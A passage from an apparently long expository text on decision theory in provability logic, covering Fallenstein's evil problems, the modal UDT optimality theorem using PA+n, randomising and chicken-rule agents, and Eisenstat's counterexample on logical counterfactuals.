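Vladimir Nesov's Problem 3, from the comments, punishes whoever is playing. Omega simulates the player, offers two boxes, and puts $100 in the one that the simulated player did not choose. A player that cannot be unpredictable gets nothing, and so would any other such player in its place. The problem resembles Allan Gibbard and William Harper's Death in Damascus, in which a man chooses between two cities and Death waits in the one it has predicted he will choose. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the usual solutions to such cases as unstable, because once the man is confident he will make one choice, he expects it to turn out badly. Problem 3 is not evidence against any particular theory, because no rival does better on it. The other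 two problems are harder to dismiss because most agents do well on them.

### The construction in provability logic

Some readers doubted that these problems were well defined. Omega's announcement describes a simulated agent that hears the same announcement, which describes a simulated agent, and so on. One reader compared this with Gödel's sentence, whose self-reference must be constructed rather than assumed. Fallenstein constructed the self-reference for decision problems, using the definitions of modal theories and problems from the previous section.

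Let T be a modal decision theory with at least two actions and at least two outcomes. In the evil problem for T, the actual agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action that T takes on this problem, and the best outcome if it takes a different action.

Write a for the actual agent's list of actions, b for a second list, and a↔b for the claim that the two lists agree on every action. The outcome formulas are:

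- F₁(a, b) = ¬(a↔b)
- F₂(a, b) = (a↔b)
- Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for every j above 2

Exactly one of these is always true. The next step is to find the action B that T takes if b and a are both T's own action:

Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F₁(B, B), ..., Fₙ(B, B)) for each action i.

T uses its outcome variables only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem guarantees a solution B made of closed formulas. The evil problem puts this solution in the second slot and leaves the first slot open for the agent:

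P(a) = F(a, B).

If both slots held the actual agent, the problem would be F(a, a), where F₁ is always false and F₂ is always true. That is the modal counterpart of Problem 3, and every agent gets the second-best outcome on it. Fixing the second slot at B gives every agent except T a chance to do better.

B is easier to calculate than its definition suggests. B agrees with itself, so F₁(B, B) is equivalent to ⊥ and F₂(B, B) to ⊤. Therefore

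Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, ..., ⊥).

In other words, B is what T does in a universe where the second-best outcome is certain.

The proof that P punishes T, and does so fairly, has four parts:

1. **P is provably extensional.** Any boxes in F(a, B) belong to B, which does not contain the variables a₁, ..., aₘ. These variables therefore stand outside all boxes, which is enough for provable extensionality.
2. **B is T's action on P.** T's action is the unique solution A of Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P₁(A), ..., Pₙ(A)). Substituting B for A turns P(A) into F(B, B), which gives the equations that define B. So B is a solution, and by uniqueness T's action is provably equivalent to it.
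3. **T gets the second-best outcome.** P₂(B) is B↔B, which is a tautology.
4. **A rival gets the best outcome.** Let T′ take action 2 if B takes action 1, and take action 1 otherwise. In symbols, T′₁ = ¬B₁, T′₂ = B₁, and any other T′ᵢ is ⊥. Exactly one of these is true, and T′ has no outcome variables, so it meets the requirements for a modal decision theory. It always disagrees with B about action 1, so P₁ holds.

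Therefore, for every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there are a provably extensional problem P and a modal decision theory T′ such that GL proves that T gets the second-best outcome on P and T′ gets the best. So no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome on every fair problem.

### A small example

Take the example theory from the previous section, T₁ = ¬□u₁ and T₂ = □u₁. To find its action on its evil problem, put ⊥ for u₁. This gives B₁ = ¬□⊥ and B₂ = □⊥, so the theory really takes action 1. For agents that take exactly one of the two actions, "differs from B" becomes

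P₁ = (a₁ ∧ □⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ ¬□⊥), P₂ = ¬P₁.

The rewards in this problem, which appeared at the end of the previous section, depend on whether PA is consistent. The theory takes action 2 only if it finds a proof that it will get the best outcome. No such proof exists, so it takes action 1 and gets outcome 2.

The rival T′ is (□⊥, ¬□⊥), which in fact takes action 2. PA proves that T′ gets the best outcome but not which action it takes. The constant agent (⊥, ⊤), which always takes action 2, also gets the best outcome. PA proves that this agent takes action 2 but not that doing so gets the best outcome, since that would require proving ¬□⊥.

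T′ is not a better theory than T in general. It does not use any information about the universe and takes action 2 on every problem, including those where action 1 is better. It also has an evil problem of its own, which reverses the rewards:

P₁ = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥), P₂ = ¬P₁.

T gets the best outcome here, as the ranks show:

| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| □U₁: does PA prove that T gets outcome 1? | true | true | false |
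| Action T takes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcome T gets | 1 | 2 | 1 |

So T takes action 1 and gets outcome 1, while T′ takes action 2 and gets outcome 2. Each theory beats its rival on the problem that targets the rival, so losing on one evil problem does not make a theory worse overall.

The shortcut for B also works for modal UDT. With two actions, modal UDT's B is the result of its search in a universe where outcome 2 occurs whatever it does. The search tries outcome 1 first, and since no action leads to it, the tests act as an implicit chicken rule, as they did for the payoff of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The result follows the same pattern, with action 1 at rank 0, action 2 at rank 1, and action 1 from rank 2 on. Modal UDT therefore takes action 1 on its evil problem, and an agent that always takes action 2 beats it. Modal UDT can win this problem with a stronger proof system,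 but the stronger version is a different decision theory with a different evil problem.

### What the proof uses

An evil problem is chosen after the theory T and depends on it, and T fails on that problem even though the winning action is available. No single fair problem makes every theory do badly, because on any fair problem a constant agent that takes the best action in the problem's table gets the best available outcome.

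The proof also needs a definition of fairness that does not limit how hard the table is to work out. Benson-Tilsen's transparency requirement, that PA can prove the payoffs, would exclude the example above and the evil problem for modal UDT, but it would not exclude every theory's evil problem. If T always takes action 1, then B is (⊤, ⊥), and T's evil problem gives the best outcome to action 2. PA easily proves both entries in that table.

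This case also shows the trouble with excluding evil problems from the class of fair ones, as some readers of *Problematic Problems for TDT* wanted to do. The simplest problem in the previous section, P₁ = a₂ and P₂ = ¬a₂, is the evil problem for "always take action 1", so a rule that excluded every problem that is evil for some theory would exclude it. One reader had similar doubts about changing the definition of fairness, and compared it to claiming that PA is complete "except for things that are like Gödel sentences".

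The same reader drew a closer parallel with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Each stronger system of arithmetic still has its own unprovable sentence. Likewise, one can patch a decision theory to act correctly on its own evil problem, but the patched theory has another, and no computable theory can contain all the patches.

The reader also said that an agent with a halting oracle could escape punishment if Omega has no oracle, because Omega could not simulate the agent. Modal agents do not have this advantage over their problems, because the formulas of a decision problem can contain boxes too. The evil problem uses boxes to express B.

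T's variables must occur only inside boxes, which ensures that T has one definite action on P. The theory T₁ = u₁, T₂ = ¬u₁ violates this condition. For this theory, the formula for B gives action 2, so the evil problem would reward action 1. That is the mirror-image problem from the previous section, where either action fits the theory's definition, so whether the theory fails would be undetermined.

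The modal definitions also rule out the trick with Alice and Bob. Two programs that differ only in a comment have the same modal description, so they take the same action on P and get the same outcome. More generally, if GL proves two theories equivalent, both fail on the same evil problem.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes a similar claim outside provability logic, about logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes TDT and updateless decision theory. It argues that for any agent one can construct a problem and a competing agent that does better, and concludes that no agent is rational in every problem if rationality means winning. Its example is a symmetrical ultimatum game, in which two players each ask for a whole number of dollars and both get what they asked for if the total is at most $10. This game is fair in Fallenstein's sense only if the opponent's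 demand does not depend on the other player's code. Fallenstein's construction is more informative on this point because GL proves that the problem is fair.

### Agents that randomise

An agent that tosses a coin can avoid some of these traps. Commenters on Problem 3 recommended choosing each box with equal probability, as a person might choose a safe combination at random to make it harder for a thief to guess. If Omega cannot predict the coin toss, the player gets the $100 half the time, and no other player can expect more.

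The same defence works against a simple random version of the evil problem. Suppose the problem has two actions, simulates the victim once using a separate coin toss, and gives the best outcome to an agent that acts differently from the simulated victim. If the victim picks each action with probability 1/2, the simulated action is equally likely to be either one, so every agent, including the victim, gets the best outcome half the time.

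Fallenstein's theorem does not cover such agents, because a modal agent takes one definite action and the formulas contain no probabilities. But Problem 2 shows how to punish a randomising agent. The prize can depend on the victim's probabilities for all the actions, rather than on one simulated action, and go to the least likely one. The reply to the randomisation defence states this for problems with three or more options. If there are N options, the smallest of the victim's probabilities is at most 1/N, because they add up to 1. The victim gets the prize with this smallest probability, while a rival that works out which option carries the prize gets it every time.

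With n options, the victim wins at most 1/n of the time, so at most half the time with two options and 10% with ten. This bound approaches zero as n grows. The victim's coin can be private, because Omega needs to know only the probabilities, not how any particular toss will land.

Omega must know the probabilities precisely, because the victim's best strategy makes all ten boxes equally likely and a tiny change in its probabilities can move the prize to another box. A commenter proposed that Omega instead estimate the probabilities by running the simulation repeatedly. If it then put the money in whichever box was chosen least often, chance would decide among them. A rival could no longer be sure that the money was in box 1 and would have about the same 10% chance as the victim.

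One reply was that Omega could inspect the victim's code and prove that the probabilities are equal. This may be difficult, because the code might use its early random bits to decide how many more to draw, with no upper limit. Another reply was that Omega could treat boxes as tied if their frequencies show no significant difference after, say, a billion runs, so the money would still go into box 1. The victim could take box 1 slightly more often than the others without Omega detecting the difference, raising its chance of getting the money slightly above 10%, but a rival that always takes box 1 would remain far ahead.

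Problem 1 does not need exact ties at all. Suppose a TDT agent takes only box B with probability q, and takes both boxes otherwise. The simulated agent does the same, with separate coin tosses, so box B is full with probability q. The real agent then averages

1,000,000q + 1,000(1−q) dollars.

The agent's average payoff changes smoothly with q and is largest at q = 1, where the agent always takes one box and gets $1 million. Any randomising lowers it. At q = 1 box B is certainly full, so the rival that takes both boxes still gets $1,001,000.

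## The optimality theorem for fair problems

Modal UDT searching in PA loses on its own evil problem because PA cannot prove what the winning action leads to. Fallenstein showed that a stronger proof system cures this kind of failure on every fair problem. For each provably extensional problem there is a true axiom that, once added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome that any agent can get there. (Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for agents that search only for proofs of limited length.)

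Fallenstein's axiom was tailored to the specific problem. Paul Christiano then suggested a stronger statement, which compares modal UDT with any rival whose behaviour modal UDT's proof system can establish. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff later noticed that the tailored axioms are unnecessary, because the consistency axioms of the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, ... are enough.

### Adding the true table as an axiom

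Let P be a provably extensional problem with m actions. Let χ(i) be the constant agent that takes action i, represented by the list with ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. Let f(i) be the outcome this agent gets, so that Pⱼ(χ(i)) is true exactly when j = f(i). We call f the problem's true table.

The axiom φ is this table written as a single formula. It is the conjunction, over all actions i, of

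Pⱼ(χ(i)), where j = f(i).

φ is true by the definition of f. In modal UDT's evil problem with two actions and two outcomes, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 1, so φ is P₂(χ(1)) ∧ P₁(χ(2)). Each conjunct is equivalent to B₁, the claim that the victim takes action 1. This claim is false at rank 1 and true at every other rank, so PA+2 proves it but PA does not.

UDT(φ) is modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ. By the deduction theorem, its test for action i and outcome j is

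□(φ → (Aᵢ→Uⱼ)).

Let k be the best outcome in the table, and let h be the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. The theorem is that UDT(φ) takes action h and gets outcome k, and that no agent gets a better outcome on P.

**No agent does better than k.** Every agent takes exactly one action. If an agent takes action i, it agrees with χ(i), so by extensionality it gets the same outcome, f(i). No value of f is better than k.

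**PA+φ proves that action h leads to outcome k.** Let A and U be the actions and outcomes of UDT(φ) on P, so that Uⱼ is equivalent to Pⱼ(A) for every j. Reason inside GL:

1. Assume φ and Aₕ.
2. The agent takes exactly one action, so A agrees with χ(h) in every place.
3. By provable extensionality, Pₖ(A) ↔ Pₖ(χ(h)).
4. One of the conjuncts of φ is Pₖ(χ(h)), so Pₖ(A) follows, and this is Uₖ.

GL therefore proves φ → (Aₕ→Uₖ), and so does PA. The agent's test for the pair (k, h) succeeds.

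**The search does not stop before it reaches (k, h).** Suppose that it stops at an earlier pair (j, i). The agent then takes action i, so Aᵢ is true. It stopped there because PA+φ proves Aᵢ→Uⱼ. Since PA proves only truths and φ is true, Aᵢ→Uⱼ is true as well, and hence Uⱼ is true. So the agent really takes action i and really gets outcome j. Now the pair (j, i) can come before (k, h) in only two ways:

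- If j is better than k, the agent has done better than any agent can.
- If j equals k and i is lower than h, then by extensionality f(i) = k, but h was the lowest-numbered action with that property.

Both are impossible, so the search stops at (k, h). The agent takes action h and gets f(h), which is k.

The proof uses extensionality throughout. Extensionality only has to be true for the steps that bound what other agents can get and rule out an early stop. But GL has to prove extensionality for the step showing that PA+φ proves Aₕ→Uₖ, because that reasoning takes place inside the agent's own proof system.

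The soundness of PA and the truth of φ are needed only to rule out an early stop. With a false axiom, the desired proof may still exist, but the agent may stop before reaching it. In the extreme case, PA+⊥ proves everything, so an agent using it stops at the first pair and takes action 1 on every problem. A consistent system can also mislead the agent. The earlier problem rewards action 2 if PA is consistent and action 1 if it is not. Adding the axiom □⊥ to PA gives a consistent system that proves A₁→U₁, so the agent takes action 1 and gets outcome 2.

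In this form the theorem is not quite trivial, even though the axiom φ gives the agent the full list of payoffs. φ describes only constant agents, so UDT(φ) has to apply the list to itself without first finding a proof that it avoids the best action. Still, whoever chooses φ must already have solved the problem, so the result gives little help in building an agent for unsolved problems until something more general replaces φ.

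### Matching a rival

The proof that Aₕ→Uₖ is a theorem of PA+φ uses only the table's entry for action h, so PA plus that entry would have been enough. Christiano suggested in a comment on the original result that the agent does not even need to know the best entry, only how some other decision theory fares. Fallenstein wrote out the proof in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

Let T be any modal decision theory, and write R for the list of its actions on P and V for the list of its outcomes there. Suppose that T in fact takes action t and gets outcome s. Let ψ be a true closed formula for which GL proves

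ψ → (Rₜ ∧ Vₛ).

If PA+ψ proves both what the rival does on this problem and that it gets outcome s, then UDT(ψ) gets s or a better outcome.

Let A and U now stand for the actions and outcomes of UDT(ψ), and reason inside GL:

1. Assume ψ and Aₜ.
2. From ψ comes Rₜ. Each agent takes exactly one action, so A and R agree in every place.
3. By provable extensionality, Uₛ ↔ Vₛ.
4. From ψ also comes Vₛ, so Uₛ follows.

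The test for the pair (s, t) therefore succeeds, so the search stops there or earlier. If it stops at (j, i), soundness and the truth of ψ make Uⱼ true, as before. The search tries outcomes from best to worst, so j is at least as good as s. Modal UDT therefore does at least as well as the rival, and an early stop causes no contradiction this time.

Fallenstein's original theorem follows when the rival is χ(h), the constant agent that takes the best action. PA alone proves which action χ(h) takes, so ψ is needed only to prove the outcome.

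The theorem's hypothesis has two parts, and a proof system may prove only one of them. Consider the problem that rewards action 2 if PA is consistent. The previous section gave two agents that win on it, (□⊥, ¬□⊥) and the constant agent that takes action 2. PA proves only one part of the hypothesis for each agent. PA+1 proves both parts for both agents, so by the theorem UDT(PA+1) gets the best outcome.

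UDT(PA) gets it too. It takes action 2 only if one of its proof searches fails, and a failed search implies that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. So PA proves A₂→¬□⊥, and therefore A₂→U₁. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Christiano's version also gives another way to interpret a loss on an evil problem. The winner is a different agent from the victim, and the victim's proof system cannot prove both what the winner does and how well it does. If those two facts are added as axioms, modal UDT does at least as well as the winner. The two agents are therefore separated by a piece of logical information, which the winner may have built in rather than worked out, as with the constant agent that takes action 2.

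### Consistency axioms are enough

Using a different axiom for each problem and each rival is awkward. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein and Herreshoff saw that one family of axioms can replace them all. This follows from the depth lemma, by which a closed formula of modal depth d has a constant truth value from rank d on.

According to the comment, the lemma was an unpublished folk theorem, proved in an alternate draft of Barasz and colleagues' paper on program cooperation. Boolos's textbook already contained a proof, according to a follow-up note.

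Let d be the modal depth of the problem, meaning the largest depth of any of its formulas Pⱼ. Then:

1. Replacing the action variables by ⊤ and ⊥ adds no boxes, so every formula Pⱼ(χ(i)) is closed and has depth at most d.
2. By the lemma, each of these formulas is constant from rank d on, and its value there is its real truth value.
3. All the conjuncts of φ are true, so they hold at every rank from d up.
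4. PA+n proves exactly the closed formulas that hold at every rank from n up. So for every n ≥ d, PA+n proves φ.

It does not follow immediately that UDT(PA+n) does what UDT(φ) does. They are different agents, and each reasons about its own behaviour. But the proof for UDT(φ) still works with ¬□ⁿ⊥ in place of φ. To show that the test for (k, h) succeeds, the axiom only has to imply φ, and GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥→φ. To rule out an early stop, the axiom only has to be true, and every PA+n is sound. This gives the theorem in its final form:

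For every provably extensional problem P there is a number n₀ such that, for all n ≥ n₀, UDT(PA+n) gets the best outcome that any agent can get on P. The number n₀ need not exceed the modal depth of P.

If a problem's formulas contain no boxes, its depth is 0, so PA is enough. This is the case for the plain problem P₁ = a₂, P₂ = ¬a₂ and for Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. The bound also answers the complaint about made-to-measure axioms, because anyone can find a sufficient n by counting nested boxes, without working out which action is best.

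Below n₀, a stronger proof system can do worse than a weaker one. Consider a problem in which action 1 leads to the best outcome if PA+1 is consistent, and action 2 does if it is not:

P₁ = (a₁ ∧ ¬□□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □□⊥), P₂ = ¬P₁.

PA+1 is consistent, so action 1 is really the best. A calculation by ranks gives the following results.

| Proof system | How the search ends | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
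| PA | No test succeeds, so the agent takes its default action | 1 | best |
| PA+1 | It finds a proof that action 2 leads to outcome 2 | 2 | second-best |
| PA+2 and up | It finds a proof that action 1 leads to outcome 1 | 1 | best |

UDT(PA) proves nothing useful here and succeeds only because its arbitrary default happens to be the right action. UDT(PA+1) cannot prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome, since that would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. It can prove that action 2 leads to the second-best outcome, so it takes action 2. From PA+2 on, the agent proves that action 1 leads to the best outcome and takes it. The problem's depth and its n₀ are both 2, so the depth bound is exact here.

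The theorem is stated for all n ≥ n₀ because success at one level of the ladder does not guarantee success at the next, as the step from PA to PA+1 shows.

### No single strength serves every problem

The previous section proved that every modal decision theory fails on some fair problem, and each UDT(PA+n) is a modal decision theory. The two theorems are compatible because of the order of their quantifiers. The optimality theorem has the form

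for every problem P there is an n₀ such that, for all n ≥ n₀, UDT(PA+n) is optimal on P.

The number n₀ comes after the problem and may depend on it. The impossibility theorem rules out the statement with the order reversed:

there is an n such that, for every problem P, UDT(PA+n) is optimal on P.

For any proposed n, the evil problem for UDT(PA+n) is a counterexample, so its n₀ must be greater than n.

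In the evil problem for UDT(PA+n) with two actions and two outcomes, the victim's formulas give action 2 at rank n+1 and action 1 at every other rank. So the victim really takes action 1, and action 2 really leads to the best outcome. The table shows how different versions of modal UDT perform on the evil problems for the first three versions.

| | UDT(PA) | UDT(PA+1) | UDT(PA+2) | UDT(PA+3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
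| Evil problem for UDT(PA) | second-best | best | best | best |
| Evil problem for UDT(PA+1) | second-best | second-best | best | best |
| Evil problem for UDT(PA+2) | second-best | second-best | second-best | best |

The pattern continues for every n. Each row is "best" from one step after the victim onward, and each column shows failures from that agent's own evil problem down. The evil problem for UDT(PA+n) has depth n+2, but UDT(PA+(n+1)) already wins it. For instance, UDT(PA+1) beats the evil problem for UDT(PA) even though PA+1 does not prove the problem's table. The agent takes action 1 at ranks 0 to 2 and action 2 from rank 3 on, where action 2 gets the best outcome.

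*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines an "escalating" version of modal UDT, in which one agent climbs the ladder by itself during its search, and finds a universe where it does badly. In this universe, an agent gets 10, 5 or 0. One action always yields 5, and the agent first tests whether the other yields 10. That test fails because passing it would require PA to prove its own consistency. Two more tests fail for obvious reasons, so the agent takes the action that yields 5, while an agent that always takes the other action does better. In general, if a fixed list of modal formulas describes how an agent climbs, the agent is a single modal decision theory and, like any other, has an evil problem.

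An agent that is not a modal decision theory can be optimal on every provably extensional modal problem. For example, a program can read the problem's formulas, count the nested boxes to find the depth d, and then act as UDT(PA+d), which is optimal on that problem by the depth bound. No single modal decision theory describes this program, because such a theory's choice depends only on what is provable about the outcomes, not on how the problem is written.

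Modal UDT searching in PA+ω, which has the axioms of every PA+n, would also be optimal on all these problems, since PA+ω is sound and proves every true closed formula of GL. But GL has no formula for provability in PA+ω, so this agent is not a modal decision theory either. In both cases, a problem that punished the agent would have to describe it, and no modal problem can. A richer language for stating problems would make such problems possible again.

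### Agents with an explicit chicken rule

Modal UDT plays chicken only implicitly, through the order of its search. According to a note under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that the theorem should also hold for the version that explicitly takes any action its proof system proves it does not take. The note gives no proof, but the argument above adapts easily.

The derivation of Aₕ→Uₖ assumes only that the agent takes exactly one action, that GL proves the problem extensional, and that the proof system proves the entry for action h. It does not depend on how the agent searches. The same reasoning works for every other entry, so a system that proves the whole table also proves, for each action i, that taking i leads to f(i).

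As in Slepnev's original agent, the chicken rule keeps a sound proof system from proving a second outcome for any action. The agent therefore finds exactly one outcome for each action, the true one, and takes the action with the best outcome.

This agent uses the whole table because it compares the outcomes of all its actions. The version that searches from the best outcome down can stop at the first success, so it needed only a single entry.

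### Does an optimal agent have to play chicken?

Both versions of modal UDT reach the best outcome by playing chicken in some form. Conversely, Benson-Tilsen argues that an agent that does not play chicken fails in some very simple universe. The first proof covers agents that test payoffs in a fixed order that they know. Such an agent's choice depends only on two numbers for each action, the payoff it tests first and the true payoff. A later argument does not require a fixed order and covers a much wider class of agents.

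The agents in this argument have finitely many actions, and a universe's payoffs can be arbitrarily large. A simple universe is a table that gives each action a payoff, and PA can prove every entry. The agent learns about the universe only by asking an oracle questions of the form "does PA prove that if I take action a, the payoff is u?" For each action in such a universe, PA proves either only the true payoff or every payoff. This is because if PA proves a wrong payoff, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the action, which makes every payoff provable.

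The agent must reach a decision for every possible combination of these patterns. One can then work out what it does in a given universe:

1. Start by supposing that every payoff is provable for every action. Note which action the agent takes.
2. For that action, change the answers so that only its true payoff is provable. Note what the agent takes now.
3. Continue in the same way until the agent takes an action that it has taken before. This is the action it really takes.

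At rank 0 every boxed formula holds, so every payoff counts as provable. At rank 1, wrong payoffs for the action the agent took at rank 0 no longer count as provable, but all payoffs for untried actions still do. Each new action adds one true payoff to what the agent knows. When an action repeats, the set of provable payoffs stops changing, and the agent takes the same action at all higher ranks. Benson-Tilsen's own proof reaches the same result by applying Löb's theorem repeatedly.

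The earlier agent without a chicken rule shows how this goes wrong. It tests 5 first for the 5-action and 0 first for the 10-action. When every payoff is provable, it records 5 and 0 and takes the 5-action. It does the same when only the true payoff is provable for the 5-action. The true payoff of the 10-action plays no part in this, so the agent would take the 5-action even if that payoff were a million.

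The general argument uses this gap. If the procedure ends in some simple universe before the agent has taken action a, it never used the true payoff of a. In a second universe that differs only in paying more for a than for any other action, every step of the procedure comes out the same, so the agent still does not take a, although a is now the best action. An agent that is optimal in all simple universes must therefore run through every action before it settles on one. Each time it moves to a new action, it plays chicken, meaning that it takes that action at a rank where PA appears to prove that it does not. After running through them all, it knows every true payoff, and to be optimal it must take the action with the highest.

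The agent does not have to try the actions in an order fixed in advance. Its choice of the next action may depend on the true payoffs it has already found, but not on the others.

Modal UDT is not a counterexample, even though it gets the best outcome in Newcomb's problem by taking one box, without ever playing chicken against the other action. It has a finite list of outcomes and the best one is known, so once it proves that an action leads to that outcome, no other action can be better. In Benson-Tilsen's setting, payoffs have no upper bound, so an action the agent has not examined could always be worth more.

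The conclusion depends on the agent reaching a decision whatever the oracle answers, even for combinations of answers that never occur. Benson-Tilsen notes that the agent only needs to decide in the cases the procedure passes through, and suspects that even this condition may be stronger than necessary. There might be an agent that runs forever on some combinations that never occur, never plays chicken, and is still optimal in every simple universe.

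Limiting the agent to questions about its own actions and their payoffs is also a substantial restriction. Benson-Tilsen found it hard to define updateless decision theory sensibly for an agent with free access to the universe's code. If two agents both use the theory, one might ask which recommendation from the theory would be best, and conclude that any agent using it in the other's position should donate all its resources to the first.

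Finally, PA must be able to prove what each action leads to, and this often fails when several agents with oracles interact. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that another agent's oracle answers yes to every question. PA may then be unable to prove any payoff for any action. The argument does not cover universes with several agents, which Benson-Tilsen considers the most interesting.

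## How much proof strength particular problems demand

The depth bound gives a level n at which PA+n is strong enough for a given fair problem. Many problems need less, and on some a stronger system does worse than a weaker one. The strength a particular problem needs has to be calculated by ranks. The general thresholds below are calculated this way from the definitions and are not published theorems.

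### Following the agent up the ranks

By extensionality, each action in a fair problem has exactly one outcome at each rank, so the problem has an outcome table at each rank. These tables can differ at low ranks, but all tables at ranks equal to or above the problem's modal depth match the true table.

UDT(PA+n) tests claims of the form "action i leads to outcome j", starting with the best outcome and, for each outcome, with action 1. At rank r a claim passes the test if it is true at every rank from n to r−1. It is false only at ranks where the agent takes action i and gets some other outcome. The agent's behaviour therefore follows a simple procedure:

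1. At ranks 0 to n there is nothing to check, so every claim passes and the agent takes action 1.
2. When the agent takes an action at rank n or above, every claim that gives this action a different outcome fails, and it keeps failing at all higher ranks.
3. At each rank above n, the agent takes the action in the first claim that has not failed. If every claim has failed, it takes action 1 by default.

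There are finitely many claims, and a claim that fails stays failed, so the agent settles on one action soon after the tables stop changing. This is the action it actually takes. Nothing below rank n affects the result of a search in PA+n, which treats the problem as a search in PA would if the problem's tables started at rank n.

Fallenstein and Soares wrote a short Haskell program that computes modal UDT's action on a given problem. Deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Modal UDT's action is much easier to find because it takes only one pass up the ranks.

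### Eisenstat's universe

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe with a safe action and a risky one. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. With 10, 5 and 0 as outcomes 1, 2 and 3, the problem is

P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥, P₂ = a₂, P₃ = a₁ ∧ □⊥.

The action variables are outside the boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the better choice, and an agent that always takes it gets 10.

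| | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What action 1 pays | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| UDT(PA) | takes 1, gets 0 | takes 2, gets 5 | takes 2, gets 5 |
| UDT(PA+1) | takes 1, gets 0 | takes 1, gets 10 | takes 1, gets 10 |

UDT(PA) takes action 1 at rank 0 and gets 0, so the claim that action 1 yields 10 is ruled out from then on. At rank 1 the agent takes action 2 because of the claim that action 2 yields 10, which also fails. The claim that action 1 yields 5 already failed at rank 0. The next claim in the list, that action 2 yields 5, is true at every rank, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

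UDT(PA+1) ignores rank 0. When it takes action 1 at rank 1 it gets 10, and the first claim in its list never fails.

To make the problem harder, replace ¬□⊥ by ¬□ᵐ⊥, where m is at least 1. Action 1 now pays 10 if PA+(m−1) is consistent and 0 otherwise, so it pays 0 at ranks below m and 10 from rank m on. UDT(PA+k) earns 10 exactly when k ≥ m:

- If k ≥ m, the first rank that counts is k, where action 1 pays 10. It also pays 10 at every later rank, so the first claim never fails.
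- If k < m, action 1 pays 0 at rank k. The claims that it pays 10 or 5 both fail there. The claim that action 2 pays 10 fails at rank k+1, and from rank k+2 on the agent takes action 2 because it pays 5.

The depth bound is exact for this family. The problem has depth m, and modal UDT needs PA+m.

This result depends on the numbering of the actions. Suppose the safe action is action 1 and the risky one is action 2. UDT(PA+k) then takes the safe action up to rank k and first tries the risky one at rank k+1. If k+1 ≥ m, the risky action yields 10 from that rank on, so the agent keeps taking it. If k+1 < m, the risky action yields 0 at rank k+1, and the agent goes back to the safe one. The threshold is therefore m−1, one level lower than before.

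In particular, UDT(PA) gets 10 in Eisenstat's original universe if the safe action comes first in its search. With this order, the agent takes the risky action only after a failed search, which implies that PA is consistent, as in the previous section. So PA proves that if the agent takes the risky action, it gets 10. If the risky action comes first, the agent can take it without a failed search, so this argument doesn't apply.

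### Why PA expects the risky action to pay nothing

Eisenstat's own agent is simpler than modal UDT. It takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. It doesn't need to search for any other proof, since action 2 clearly yields 5. This agent takes action 1 only at rank 0, as UDT(PA) does when the risky action comes first.

PA doesn't merely fail to prove that action 1 pays 10. It proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. A slightly shortened version of Eisenstat's argument goes as follows, reasoning inside PA:

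1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then its search succeeded, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10".
2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Together these give a PA proof that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

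Eisenstat used this as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. Roughly, the conjecture was that if PA proves φ→ψ easily, and proves φ→¬ψ only with much more difficulty or not at all, then ψ would have been true if φ had been true. In Eisenstat's universe, the conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. It is hard to believe that the consistency of arithmetic depends on which action an agent takes.

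Eisenstat locates the fault in step 1, which infers the result of the search from the action, even though the search causes the action. Causal reasoning with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, avoids this by cutting the links between an action and its causes before working out the action's effects. Step 1 is logically valid, but Eisenstat argues that it is the wrong kind of inference for a counterfactual, and that logic has no good equivalent of cutting the links.

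The problem also arises when the agent searches only proofs up to length N. PA still proves that action 1 yields 0, with a proof whose length grows only like the logarithm of N. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, using a proof that simulates the agent and shows that it does not take action 1. But any such proof must be longer than N, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. The wrong payoff, 0, therefore has a much shorter proof than the right one, 10.

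PA+1 helps because it allows running a different agent, UDT(PA+1), which takes action 1 at every rank. PA proves that this agent takes action 1, and PA+1 proves that it gets 10. PA+1 does not help evaluate action 1 for the original agent, UDT(PA), because it proves that UDT(PA) never takes that action. It therefore proves "if UDT(PA) takes action 1, it gets u" for every payoff u.

### A hierarchy of evil problems

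An agent needs a strong proof system in Eisenstat's universe because of the payoffs, and in an evil problem because it has to act differently from the victim to get the best outcome.

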